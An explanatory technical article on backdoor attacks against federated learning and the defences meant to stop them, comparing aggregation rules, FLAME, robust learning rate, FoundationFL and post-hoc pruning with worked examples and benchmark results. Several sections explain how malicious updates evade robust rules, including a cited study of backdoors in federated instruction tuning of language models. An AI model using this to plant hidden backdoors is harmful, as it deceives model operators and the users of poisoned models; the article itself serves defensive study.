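# Backdoor removal and aggregation rules in federated learning

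## Aggregation rules, backdoors and what compatibility means

Federated learning trains one shared model across many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, which keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for data on mobile devices, which is often too private or too large to copy to a data centre. According to *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), Google uses it for next-word prediction in the Gboard keyboard, and WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

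Because the server never inspects the data behind an update, a malicious client can use its updates to plant a backdoor in the shared model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the model give an output chosen by the attacker when an input contains a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a street-sign detector that works normally except that it classifies stop signs with a certain sticker as speed-limit signs.

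Some defences replace or modify the aggregation rule, the function that turns one round's client updates into a single change to the shared model. Others leave the rule alone and clean the model afterwards, undo a known attacker's contribution, or ask clients to check the result. Designers often say these add-ons work with any aggregation rule. Judging that claim requires knowing what the common rules compute and when in a training round each defence acts.

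### One round, and where a backdoor enters

The server holds the shared model, called the global model, and training repeats four steps.

1. The server picks some clients, usually at random, and sends them the current global model. For phones, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, put a realistic population at ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 picked per round.
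2. Each picked client trains its copy on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each client sends back its update, the difference between its locally trained model and the global model it received.
4. The server applies the aggregation rule to the updates and adds the result to the global model.

Write $w_t$ for the global model in round $t$, $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$ for the $n$ updates, $A$ for the aggregation rule and $\eta$ for a step size that the server sets. Step 4 is then

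$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n).$$

A backdoor enters at step 2 or step 3. The attacker either tampers with the malicious client's training data or alters the trained model directly before the client sends its update. In both cases the server receives a list of numbers in the same format as every other client's. Step 4 mixes that list into the global model, which honest clients receive as their starting point in step 1 of the next round. The attacker can act only in rounds when the server picks a malicious client. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, with 30 clients per round, a malicious share of 3.3% meant about one malicious update per round, and a share of 0.33% meant about one every ten rounds.

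Two numbers describe how far an attack got. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For a set $\tilde D$ of triggered test inputs, a model $f$ and a chosen output $\tau$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in \tilde D \text{ with } f(x)=\tau}{|\tilde D|}.$$

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attacker needs both clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) to be high, since nobody would deploy a model that failed on ordinary inputs. A defence has to lower the ASR while preserving clean accuracy. A low ASR alone proves little. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that resetting the weights to random values removes any backdoor but leaves a useless model. The ASR can also be above zero without a backdoor. If the test set includes triggered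 images that already belong to the attacker's class, a perfectly accurate classifier with no backdoor still has an ASR of 10% over ten equally common classes.

Most of the difficulty for defenders comes from non-IID data, meaning client datasets that differ in distribution. If each client held a random sample of the training examples, its training objective would match the overall objective on average. Real clients hold whatever their users produced, and McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID setting as one in which a client's objective may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall one. The handwriting dataset that Sun and colleagues used is a mild case, with 3,383 writers who each have their own style. Honest updates therefore differ from one another, and an unusual update may come from an attacker or from someone with unusual handwriting.

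### The basic rules

FedAvg, the standard rule, is an average. It exists in an equal-weight version and a version that weights each client by the size of its dataset $|D_i|$:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad A = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,\Delta_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}.$$

McMahan and colleagues introduced the weighted version as an average of whole models, which is equivalent when $\eta = 1$ because the weights add up to one. The benchmark *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses equal weights because the server cannot check dataset sizes and a malicious client can exaggerate its own to gain influence. Dao and colleagues also found that published attack studies differ in which version they run, so "FedAvg" may refer to different baselines in different papers.

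Neither version limits what one client can do. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no weighted sum of the updates, with all weights non-zero, tolerates even one Byzantine client, meaning one that behaves arbitrarily. If that client knows the other updates, it can make the sum equal any value.

Robust aggregation rules are designed to limit the influence of outlying updates. The simplest treat each coordinate (each single weight of the model) separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two of them. The coordinate-wise median takes, for coordinate $k$, the middle of the $n$ submitted values:

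$$A_k = \mathrm{median}\{\Delta_{1,k},\dots,\Delta_{n,k}\}.$$

The trimmed mean discards the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the set $U_k$ of those that remain:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{x\in U_k} x.$$

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, works on whole updates. The server assumes that at most $f$ clients are malicious. It gives every update a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and keeps the one update with the lowest score:

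$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2, \qquad A = \Delta_{i^*}\ \text{ with }\ i^*=\arg\min_i s(i).$$

$N(i)$ is the set of those nearest neighbours. The guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker. A common variant, m-Krum, keeps the $m$ lowest-scoring updates and averages them.

Norm clipping leaves the average in place and limits the length of what goes into it. With a threshold $M$,

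$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\lVert\Delta_i\rVert/M)}.$$

The server leaves updates shorter than $M$ unchanged and shrinks longer ones to length $M$ without changing their direction. Sun and colleagues write the formula as a sum; the factor $1/n$ turns it into an average.

### Five updates

Suppose the model has a single weight and five clients take part. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.075. The fifth is malicious and sends 6.0.

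Equal-weight FedAvg gives 10.3 / 5 = 2.06, almost double the honest average. Weighting by number of examples can give a worse result. If each honest client has 100 examples and the malicious client reports 600, the weighted average is 4.03. The median is 1.1. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values, here the attacker's 6.0 and an honest client's 0.9, gives (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3) / 3, or about 1.13.

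With one assumed attacker, Krum scores each update using its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours. The update 1.0 has two neighbours at a distance of 0.1, so it scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.05 each, 1.3 scores 0.13, and 6.0 scores 46.1. Krum picks 1.0, which has the lowest score. Implementation details can change the result even in this small example. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slight adaptation of Krum that discards one fewer of the farthest updates, which would pick 1.1 here.

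Now let the malicious client send 1.05 instead.

| Rule | Malicious update 6.0 | Malicious update 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, equal weights | 2.06 | 1.07 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Krum, one attacker assumed | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Norm clipping, $M = 1.5$ | 1.16 | 1.07 |

In the right-hand column, the median and Krum both return exactly the malicious value, while FedAvg gives it only a fifth of the weight. A single number near 1 can hardly hide a backdoor, but a real model has millions of coordinates. An update can be close to the honest ones by every distance these rules measure and still move the model slightly towards the attacker's behaviour.

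### A backdoor need not be an outlier

Fenaux and colleagues turn this point into a general argument. They measure an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the expected average of the malicious updates and the expected average of the honest ones. Rules that look for outliers or bound their influence work better as $\delta$ grows. But any such rule must accept some updates for the model to learn, so they conclude that there is always a deviation small enough for a backdoored update to pass. Whether an update that small plants a working backdoor also depends on how often the attacker takes part and how strongly honest training counteracts it. In their experiments, attacks fitted to each of 13 defences broke all of them with at most four malicious clients out of 20, which suggests that this weakness can be exploited in practice.

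The proofs behind the robust rules leave room for this. Blanchard and colleagues show that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the direction of honest training, provided that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and do not scatter too widely. Non-IID data breaks that condition. Yin and colleagues likewise assume that all honest machines sample from the same distribution, and they prove that even the best possible rule leaves an error of order

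$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nm}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the malicious share, $m$ the number of machines and $N$ the number of examples on each. The malicious machines' influence is therefore bounded, and it shrinks with their share, but it does not vanish. Both results concern progress on the main task. A model can make excellent progress there with a backdoor in it.

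*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studies poisoning in which many clients each hold a few poisoned examples, perhaps without knowing it. Krum kept the attack success rate near zero while clean clients were in the majority, but it could not handle poison spread this thinly, because the clients' updates looked normal. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), on federated intrusion detection, similarly describes Krum and the trimmed mean as protecting against generic poisoning but not stopping strong targeted backdoors.

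### Where defences sit

If the rule cannot catch everything, a defender can add something elsewhere in the round. Dao and colleagues sort defences into four positions.

- **At the client.** The defence changes local training or adds noise to the update before the client sends it.
- **Before aggregation.** The server examines the list of updates and removes or alters suspicious ones.
- **Inside aggregation.** The server replaces the average with another function, such as the median.
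- **After aggregation.** The server changes the global model itself, for instance by limiting the size of its weights and adding noise.

Authors use "after" in two ways. Dao and colleagues mean after the server has computed a new global model, which happens every round, whereas Nguyen and colleagues use it only for repairing a model once training has finished. The difference matters because a model that the server changes between rounds goes back to the clients, including malicious ones, and all the next updates start from it. After the last round, no further updates arrive that could interact with the repair or plant the backdoor again.

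One defence may also occupy several positions. Fenaux and colleagues describe FLAME as grouping updates by direction to find malicious ones, clipping the rest to the median length and then adding noise.

FedSecurity, a component of the open-source federated learning library FedML, has these positions as separate places in its code. Han, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *FedSecurity*, describe the design; the paper appeared at the KDD data-mining conference in 2024 as *FedMLSecurity*. The server's aggregation function runs three stages in order, and each stage has a hook, a slot into which a developer can put a defence:

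- `defend_before_aggregation` takes the list of client models and returns a list of the same type.
- `defend_on_aggregation` takes the list and returns one combined model. If no defence occupies this slot, the server runs its ordinary rule.
- `defend_after_aggregation` takes the global model and returns a changed one.

The hooks also differ in the arguments they receive. The first two, defined in FedSecurity's *defense_base.py*, both receive a list with one entry per client, containing a sample count and that client's numbers. The second hook also receives the base aggregation function, from FedAvg or another method, so a defence can wrap the existing rule instead of discarding it. FedSecurity's *crfl_defense.py* uses the third hook to implement CRFL, a defence that clips the global model and adds noise. This hook receives the global model but no information about individual clients.

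Whether a given rule runs before or inside aggregation is partly a programmer's choice. Dao and colleagues classify Krum, the median and the trimmed mean as "inside aggregation", while Han and colleagues classify the same three as "before". Both are defensible, because Krum can discard all updates but one and pass that one to FedAvg, which returns it unchanged. SEED-VT's *Defenses (PPFL techniques)*, the documentation of another testing library, describes its Krum and trimmed mean this way, as plugins that replace the set of updates the backend will average. A system can thus run FedAvg's code unmodified and still compute Krum. "The aggregation rule stays unchanged" is therefore a claim about the code, and is of very little use to someone who wants to know how the system behaves under attack.

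### Three senses of compatibility

It helps to split the claim that a defence is compatible with an aggregation rule into three.

**Interface compatibility** means that the server can add a defense without changing the aggregation rule's code. For example, CRFL takes a finished global model as input, so the server can run it after either FedAvg or the median.

**Information compatibility** means that the defence gets the inputs it needs. For example, FedRecover, which rebuilds a model once the server has identified the malicious clients, needs a stored copy of every client's update from every round. A server that received only the sum of the updates does not have these copies.

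**Effect compatibility** means that the pair protects the model without damaging it. For example, *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) reports that a distributed backdoor attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.02 against the median alone, but 0.51 against the median inside GAS, a method that builds on an existing robust rule.

GAS runs without error when the median is used as a component, but the combination protects far worse than the median alone. FoundationFL, another method in the same table, adds synthetic updates to the clients' updates and then applies the median to both. Its ASR stayed at 0.02. Both methods are compatible with the median as software, so only a test against an attack shows the difference in protection.

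The claim that a method "works with any aggregation rule" tends to come from how the method is written down. The rule appears in the description of a training round as a placeholder, such as the $A$ in the first formula above. If the method only needs $A$ to turn a list of updates into one vector, then every rule fits, and the authors can truthfully say so before running any experiment. But the placeholder only specifies the shape of the inputs and outputs, not whether the server has those inputs. For example, FedSecurity's first two hooks have an optional argument for "extra info" such as data or a previous model, so a defence that relies on clean data will fit the slot even on a server that has none. Dao and colleagues object to some published defences because they rely on the server holding clean data, which contradicts the privacy purpose of federated learning.

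Cao and colleagues do more than most to support their claim that FedRecover is independent of the aggregation rule. They tested it with FedAvg, the median and the trimmed mean, against several attacks including a backdoor attack. The tests are evidence of effect compatibility for those three rules, but it is less clear whether this extends to Krum. FedRecover replaces most client updates with estimates, and small errors in the estimates have only a small effect on the median and the trimmed mean. If no coordinate of any estimate is off by more than a given amount, no coordinate of the output is either. Krum keeps a single update, so when two scores are close, a tiny error can switch the output from one client's update to another's. This may do no harm in practice, but tests on the other three rules cannot show whether it does.

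FedSecurity's claim of interface compatibility goes well beyond its experimental evidence. Han and colleagues list eight federated training methods as compatible with the library, but ran their experiments with FedAvg. Even with FedAvg, m-Krum failed on a recurrent network for text and FoolsGold, a defence that reweights similar updates, failed on an image network, with accuracy that stopped improving. They attribute this to both defences excluding or down-weighting honest clients whose contributions the model needed in the early rounds. Establishing effect compatibility for a given pair requires running the rule alone and then with the defence, on non-IID data and against an attacker who knows about both, and reporting ASR and clean accuracy each time.

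## Defences built into the aggregation rule

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum replace FedAvg with another function. Later designs keep more of the existing rule. Robust learning rate computes the usual average, then determines for each weight whether to follow it. FLAME averages a filtered and clipped subset of the updates and adds noise. FoundationFL adds artificial updates to the clients' updates, then applies an ordinary median or trimmed mean to the combined set. All of these rules require the individual updates, so a server that sees only their sum cannot run them in this form.

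### Robust learning rate

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, start from a conjecture. Honest clients and attackers want different final models, so on at least some weights they should push in different directions. The server therefore holds a vote on every coordinate. Each update votes +1 or −1 according to its sign there, and the server compares the size of the total with a threshold $\theta$:

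$$\eta_k = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_{i,k})\right| \ge \theta,\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad w_{t+1,k} = w_{t,k} + \eta_k A_k.$$

With ten clients and a threshold of 4, if eight updates would raise a weight and two would lower it, the total is 6 and the server follows the average as usual. If six would raise it and four would lower it, the total is 2, and the server moves the weight in the opposite direction to the average. This reversal is meant to drive the model away from the attacker's goal. When each client takes a single gradient step, the average update reduces the clients' loss, so the reversed step increases it. But the vote does not identify who caused a disagreement, so the server also reverses the update to a weight when honest clients are split over it.

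This rule keeps all of FedAvg, including the weighting by dataset size, and adds only a plus or minus sign for each coordinate. The threshold has to exceed the number of malicious clients in the round, so the server needs a rough estimate of that number.

With 10% malicious clients, FedAvg ended with an ASR of 100% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images that Ozdayi and colleagues divided evenly at random. Robust learning rate reduced this to zero, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. On handwritten digits divided by writer, a non-IID setting, the ASR fell from 99.5% to zero and clean accuracy from 98.5% to 95.2%. More attackers led to a larger loss of clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST it was 89.6% with 20% malicious clients and 82.5% with 40%, against roughly 93% for FedAvg in both cases. Ozdayi and colleagues had raised the threshold from 12 to 20 votes out of 40 to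 match the larger number of attackers, and a higher threshold reverses updates on more of the coordinates where honest clients disagree. Their convergence proof also assumes that any coordinate fails the vote with a probability below one quarter, a demanding assumption when clients have very different data.

Ozdayi and colleagues describe robust learning rate as agnostic to the aggregation function because it changes only the step size, but their appendix shows that it does not work well with every rule. They combined it with sign aggregation, in which the server keeps only the majority sign for each coordinate. On the clothing images with a plus-shaped trigger, the best setting they found for this rule used robust learning rate and still left an ASR of 92.1%. With the median, the best setting for the same trigger did not use robust learning rate.

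The vote can also remove an existing backdoor if it is switched on partway through training. On the clothing images, Ozdayi and colleagues trained with plain FedAvg until round 41, when the ASR was 100%, and then switched the vote on. By round 124 the ASR was zero and clean accuracy was 93.1%. The backdoor was harder to remove on the non-IID digits. A threshold of 7, which had worked when the vote was on from the start of training, cut the ASR from 99% to 2%, but the ASR climbed back to 45% by round 500. A threshold of 8 held it to 1.4%, but clean accuracy fell from above 97% at the switch to 93.4% at the end.

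### FLAME

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combines filtering, clipping and noise so that each can be milder than it would need to be on its own.

1. It computes the cosine distance, a measure of angle, between every pair of local models. Scaling a vector up does not change its angle, so an attacker cannot hide or stand out here by size.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and labels the rest outliers. FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to $n/2+1$, so only a group with a majority of the clients can count as a cluster. The server drops everyone outside it.
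3. It measures the length of all $n$ updates, including those it has just dropped, and takes the median length $S_t$.
4. It shortens every remaining update longer than $S_t$ to that length.
5. It averages the $L$ remaining updates with equal weights and adds random Gaussian noise in proportion to $S_t$.

If $K$ is the set of clients that survive step 2, the whole round is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i\in K}\Delta_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{S_t}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal N(0,\lambda^2S_t^2).$$

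The constant $\lambda$ sets the noise level. The formula still contains an equal-weight average, but FLAME changes both the inputs to that average and its output. FLAME drops the weighting by dataset size for the usual reason that a malicious client can lie about how much data it has.

Older filters split the updates into two groups and always discarded the smaller one. This removes honest clients when nobody is attacking, and can fail when attackers plant several different backdoors at once, since some malicious updates may end up in the larger group. FLAME instead treats any update outside the majority cluster as an outlier, however many kinds of outlier there are. It sets the clipping bound to the median length of all clients' updates, which keeps the bound within the range of honest lengths as long as most clients are honest.

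Clipping and filtering matter because noise strong enough to remove a backdoor by itself also greatly reduces accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on network traffic from household devices, with 40 malicious clients out of 100. Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a standard deviation of 0.10, where clean accuracy was 54.2%. After clustering, a tenth of that noise was enough, and clean accuracy was 80.5%. With both clustering and clipping, clean accuracy was 100% at the same reduced noise level. The theoretical argument for the noise level comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that changing a few training examples barely changes the algorithm's output, which limits the backdoor that poisoned examples can plant. Nguyen and colleagues prove the link between their noise level and this guarantee for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks.

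On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, FLAME reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of an attack that kept its updates close to honest ones from 81.9% without a defence to 0%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. In another test, malicious clients varied their share of poisoned data to blend into the honest cluster. FLAME's filter alone left an ASR of 100%, but adding clipping and noise brought it to zero.

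### FoundationFL

FoundationFL is the method in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, whose answer to the title's question is no. It leaves the median or trimmed mean exactly as it is and changes the list of updates that the rule receives. The server first builds two artificial vectors. In each coordinate, $g_{\max}$ holds the largest submitted value and $g_{\min}$ the smallest. Every client then gets a score, its distance to the nearer of these two:

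$$s_i = \min\{\lVert \Delta_i-g_{\max}\rVert,\ \lVert \Delta_i-g_{\min}\rVert\}.$$

The server picks the update with the highest score, the one farthest from both extremes, makes $m$ copies of it, and runs the median or trimmed mean over all $n+m$ vectors. In most of the experiments $m$ was half of $n$. (The paper's text also calls a high score a sign of malice, which cannot be right if the server copies the update that has it.)

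The conference slides for *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* give three small updates, each with four coordinates, to try this on:

| Coordinate | First update | Second update | Third update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The largest values form the vector (1.6, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9), and the smallest form the first update. The first update therefore scores 0, the second scores 1.17 and the third scores 1.25, so the server copies the third. Every value in the third update is either the largest or the smallest submitted for its coordinate, and the update is far from both extreme vectors only because it takes some values from each. This is why the server needs a robust rule afterwards instead of simply applying the chosen update.

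The copies that FoundationFL adds are meant to make the list of updates more uniform, so that outlying values affect the result less. It was tested on CIFAR-10 against a distributed backdoor attack, in which each attacker trains on one piece of the trigger. There were 20 malicious clients out of 100, and all clients took part in every round. The attack success rate was 84% against the median and 96% against the trimmed mean, and adding the copies reduced these to 2% and 1%. The method also reduced the error that the median adds when there is no attack. On Fashion-MNIST without an attack, the error rate was 18% for FedAvg, 23% for the median alone and 18% for the median with FoundationFL.

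FoundationFL can be added to a server that already uses the median or trimmed mean, but a server that uses FedAvg has to switch to one of those rules for it to work. When the server applied FedAvg to the same longer list of updates, a scaled backdoor attack on handwritten digits still had an ASR of 59%, compared with 70% for FedAvg alone. An average gives the copied update the weight of all its copies and does not limit extreme values.

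The guarantee does not fully cover the actual algorithm, because the proof assumes that the server makes the synthetic updates from its own clean data, whereas the algorithm copies an update from one of the clients, who may be malicious. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 50 copies, malicious updates make up 20 of the 150 in the list if the copied update is honest, and 70 of the 150, just under half, if it is malicious. In the second case, the median would still fall within the range of honest values, but possibly at its far end. When the server applied the selected update alone, the scaled attack reached an ASR of 100%, which suggests that a malicious update can be selected. With the median or trimmed mean, the ASR was 2%, so either malicious updates were rarely selected or the rule limited their effect.

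The paper also assumes that the attacker knows every client's update and the server's rule but cannot learn the synthetic updates, because the server is secure. However, the score is calculated only from the clients' updates, so such an attacker could work out the synthetic updates. The paper's two adaptive attacks do not target the selection step, and it is an open question how FoundationFL would perform against one that did.

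### The BackFed tests

Each of these papers uses its own attacks, number of malicious clients and data. BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, tests many aggregation rules under the same conditions, but its results don't include FoundationFL.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data, and the server picked ten at random each round. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, so a typical round had one malicious update, and about a third of rounds had none. The attacker did not know the server's aggregation rule, and the server had no clean data. Each run began with a model that FedAvg had trained for 2,000 rounds. The server then trained it under the defence for 300 rounds with no attack, 300 with the attack, and 300 after the attack had stopped.

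The table shows results for a fixed trigger, a small pattern that never changes. In the repeated attack, a malicious client poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples whenever the server picked it. "Final ASR" is the average over the last 30 attack rounds, and "lifespan" is the number of rounds the ASR stayed above 50% after the attack. In the single attack, the malicious clients all took part in one round and scaled up their updates.

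| Rule | Final ASR, repeated attack (%) | Highest ASR, repeated attack (%) | Lifespan (rounds) | ASR, single scaled attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 6 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 94.6 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 0 | 75.8 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 100.0 | 97 | 0.0 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 59.4 | 127 | 0.0 |

The 11.3% attack success rate for robust learning rate makes the defence look more effective than it was. The rate had been at 100% earlier in the attack, and the backdoor was still active for 97 rounds afterwards, so the rate must have swung widely. An operator who released the model at the wrong moment would have included a working backdoor.

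Against the repeated attack, FLAME did worse than no defence, with a final ASR of 84.2% compared with 58.2% for FedAvg. It caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of all updates were malicious, so rejecting updates at random would have done better. These figures imply that FLAME rejected around four in ten updates, nearly all of them honest, which raised the malicious share of the remaining updates from about 15% to about 23%. Nguyen and colleagues had described this failure in other filters, which strengthened the attack by removing many honest updates and few malicious ones.

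The most effective attacks optimised the trigger against the current global model instead of using a fixed pattern. One of them, IBA, ended at 100% ASR against every rule in the table except robust learning rate, where it peaked at 100% and ended at 60.8%. Another, A3FL, ended at 31.9% against Krum, 64.5% against robust learning rate and at least 90% against the others. No aggregation rule can prevent all of this, because an optimised trigger can fool even a model trained only on honest updates. Dao and colleagues observed an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning had begun.

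### Why the ranking reverses

A scaled update has extreme values in many coordinates. The trimmed mean drops those values, and norm clipping shortens the whole update, so both nearly eliminate the single attack. FedAvg does neither, so the scaled updates dominate the sum. In the repeated attack, the malicious updates are of ordinary size and differ only subtly from honest ones, so the trimmed mean removes little of their influence.

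Krum showed the opposite pattern, usually rejecting the malicious update in the repeated attack but failing against the single attack. In the repeated attack, the update from one client training partly on poisoned data tends to differ slightly from the rest. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates in the single attack are far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum favours updates with close neighbours. Its scores count $n-f-2$ neighbours, so a distant group can be selected for its closeness only if it has at least $n-f-1$ members, which is more attackers than Krum's guarantee allows in one round. The failure therefore reflects a broken assumption and need not recur elsewhere. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, with 30 clients per round, the ASR for Krum under the same attack was 0.6%.

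Other test conditions reverse the order again. In the FLAME paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, Krum had an ASR of 100% and the median 0%. The distributed attack that reached 84% against the median in the FoundationFL paper ended at 16.2% in BackFed, where the attackers did not all take part at once and so rarely delivered the pieces of the trigger together. The claim that the median stops backdoors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attackers take part in each round and what they send.

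It is more surprising that the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging. A likely reason is that it also removes the honest updates that would have counteracted the backdoor. Suppose positive values of some weight strengthen the backdoor. Three honest clients have no relevant data and send 0.1 each. A fourth has many examples that contradict the backdoor and sends −1.0. The malicious client sends 0.2. FedAvg gives −0.10, which weakens the backdoor. The median and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end both give 0.1, which strengthens the backdoor. Both rules ignore the −1.0 because it is an outlier, although it comes from the only client with useful evidence. Dao and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, but it fits the way the ranking of the rules changes between datasets. On FEMNIST the median did better than FedAvg against the repeated attack (26.4% against 65.2%),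 while the trimmed mean still did worse (85.6%).

### How long a backdoor lasts

Once the attack stops, honest updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, its ASR stayed above 50% for 263 of the remaining 300 rounds under FedAvg, but for only 6 under the median and 20 under the trimmed mean, even though the backdoor had grown stronger under the trimmed mean. A server operator who expects to catch attackers eventually may care more about quick recovery than about a low ASR during the attack. Against IBA, the ASR stayed above 50% to the end of the test under both the median and the trimmed mean.

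The server's step size $\eta$, also called the server learning rate, has a large effect on both properties. For equal-weight FedAvg, with $W_i = w_t+\Delta_i$ as client $i$'s trained model, the update formula rearranges to

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,w_t + \eta\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i.$$

At $\eta=0.1$, nine tenths of the old global model carries over into the next round, so a backdoor enters and leaves slowly. At $\eta=1$, the server replaces the model with the new average every round, so a backdoor takes hold faster and also disappears faster once only honest updates arrive. Dao and colleagues confirmed this pattern for FedAvg and recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6. Their main tests used 0.1 for every defence with such a setting, which probably contributes to the backdoor's long lifespan under FedAvg. An operator can therefore change how FedAvg behaves under attack without changing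 the aggregation rule, but a value that slows a backdoor's entry also slows its removal.

### Honest outliers and the cost of switching

Aggregation rules that penalise disagreement between clients most disadvantage those with unusual data. If only three clients in ten have examples of a rare character, their updates may move the weights for that character in one direction while the other clients' updates show no consistent direction. Robust learning rate can then reverse the change those three clients need. The median ignores their updates, and FLAME may drop them. In FEMNIST rounds without any malicious client, FLAME rejected 39.3% of the updates, and clean accuracy was 72.6%.

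Dao and colleagues also trained models from scratch under each rule, with no attack. On FEMNIST, clean accuracy was 74.8% for FedAvg, 73.3% for norm clipping, 70.8% for the trimmed mean, 68.2% for Krum, 54.1% for the median and 27.9% for robust learning rate. The last figure is far below anything Ozdayi and colleagues reported, and the difference may come from the threshold, the data or both. Such low accuracy may help explain the rule's ASR of 0.2% against the repeated fixed-trigger attack on FEMNIST, since a defence that prevents the model from learning its main task will often prevent it from learning a backdoor too.

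However, the ASR comes from a model that FedAvg had already trained, while the clean accuracy comes from a model trained under the defence throughout. An operator who adds a rule to an existing system is in the first situation. Dao and colleagues found they had to run the new rule without attackers for a warm-up period before testing it in that situation, which took 300 rounds for CIFAR-10. A rule affects the model that clients start from, and therefore the updates it receives in the next round. Norm clipping, for example, limits how far the global model moves in one round, which changes how far clients' models are from it in the next. Until training adjusts to the new rule, results reflect the effects of switching as much as those of the rule itself.

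A real server cannot ensure 300 rounds without attackers, and if it changes its rule because it suspects a backdoor, the attack has already begun. The late-switching experiment by Ozdayi and colleagues is closer to that case because the attackers were active before and after the change. In the non-IID setting, the backdoor returned under a threshold that had worked when used from the first round. This suggests that an operator who changes the rule on a trained model has to tune it again, without triggered examples to show whether the new setting works.

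## Cleaning the global model after training

An operator who suspects a backdoor in a trained model can use post-hoc removal, which modifies the model after training to erase any backdoor. The server can keep its existing aggregation rule.

Let $w_T$ be the global model after the last round. The server computes

$$\hat w = R(w_T, S),$$

where $R$ is the removal procedure and $S$ is any extra information it uses. The aggregation rule helped to produce $w_T$ but does not appear in $R$, so the server can run the same removal code after FedAvg, the median or Krum. Malicious clients also get no later round in which to undo the repair.

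The hard part is choosing $S$, because tests on ordinary inputs do not show the server what to erase. If the server has clean examples, it can delete the parts of the network that those examples barely use, which may contain the backdoor. If it has none, it can ask the clients which parts their data use. It can also try to generate inputs that resemble triggered ones and train the model to stop reacting to them. All three methods leave the aggregation rule unchanged but need data or client cooperation that ordinary training does not require.

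### Federated pruning

In 2018 Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed Fine-Pruning for models trained in one place. It runs clean images through the network and deletes the neurons that stay mostly inactive, until accuracy on validation images drops. It targets these neurons because one that does little on clean images may be there to detect the trigger. A federated server usually has no representative clean images, so *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) has the clients measure neuron activity instead. The procedure works on the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, where each neuron is a filter that slides across the image.

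1. Each client runs its own training images through the finished model and records the average activation of every neuron in that layer.
2. Each client ranks the neurons by activation and sends the ranking to the server.
3. The server averages the rankings and deletes neurons one after another, starting with the least active. It stops when accuracy on a small validation set falls by more than 1% between two checks. A server without such a set can send the deletion order to the clients and ask them to report accuracy on their own data.
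4. The clients train the pruned model for about ten more rounds to recover lost accuracy.
5. The server looks for extreme weights in the same layer. It sets a weight to zero if it lies outside $\mu \pm \Delta\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights and $\Delta$ is a number the server chooses.

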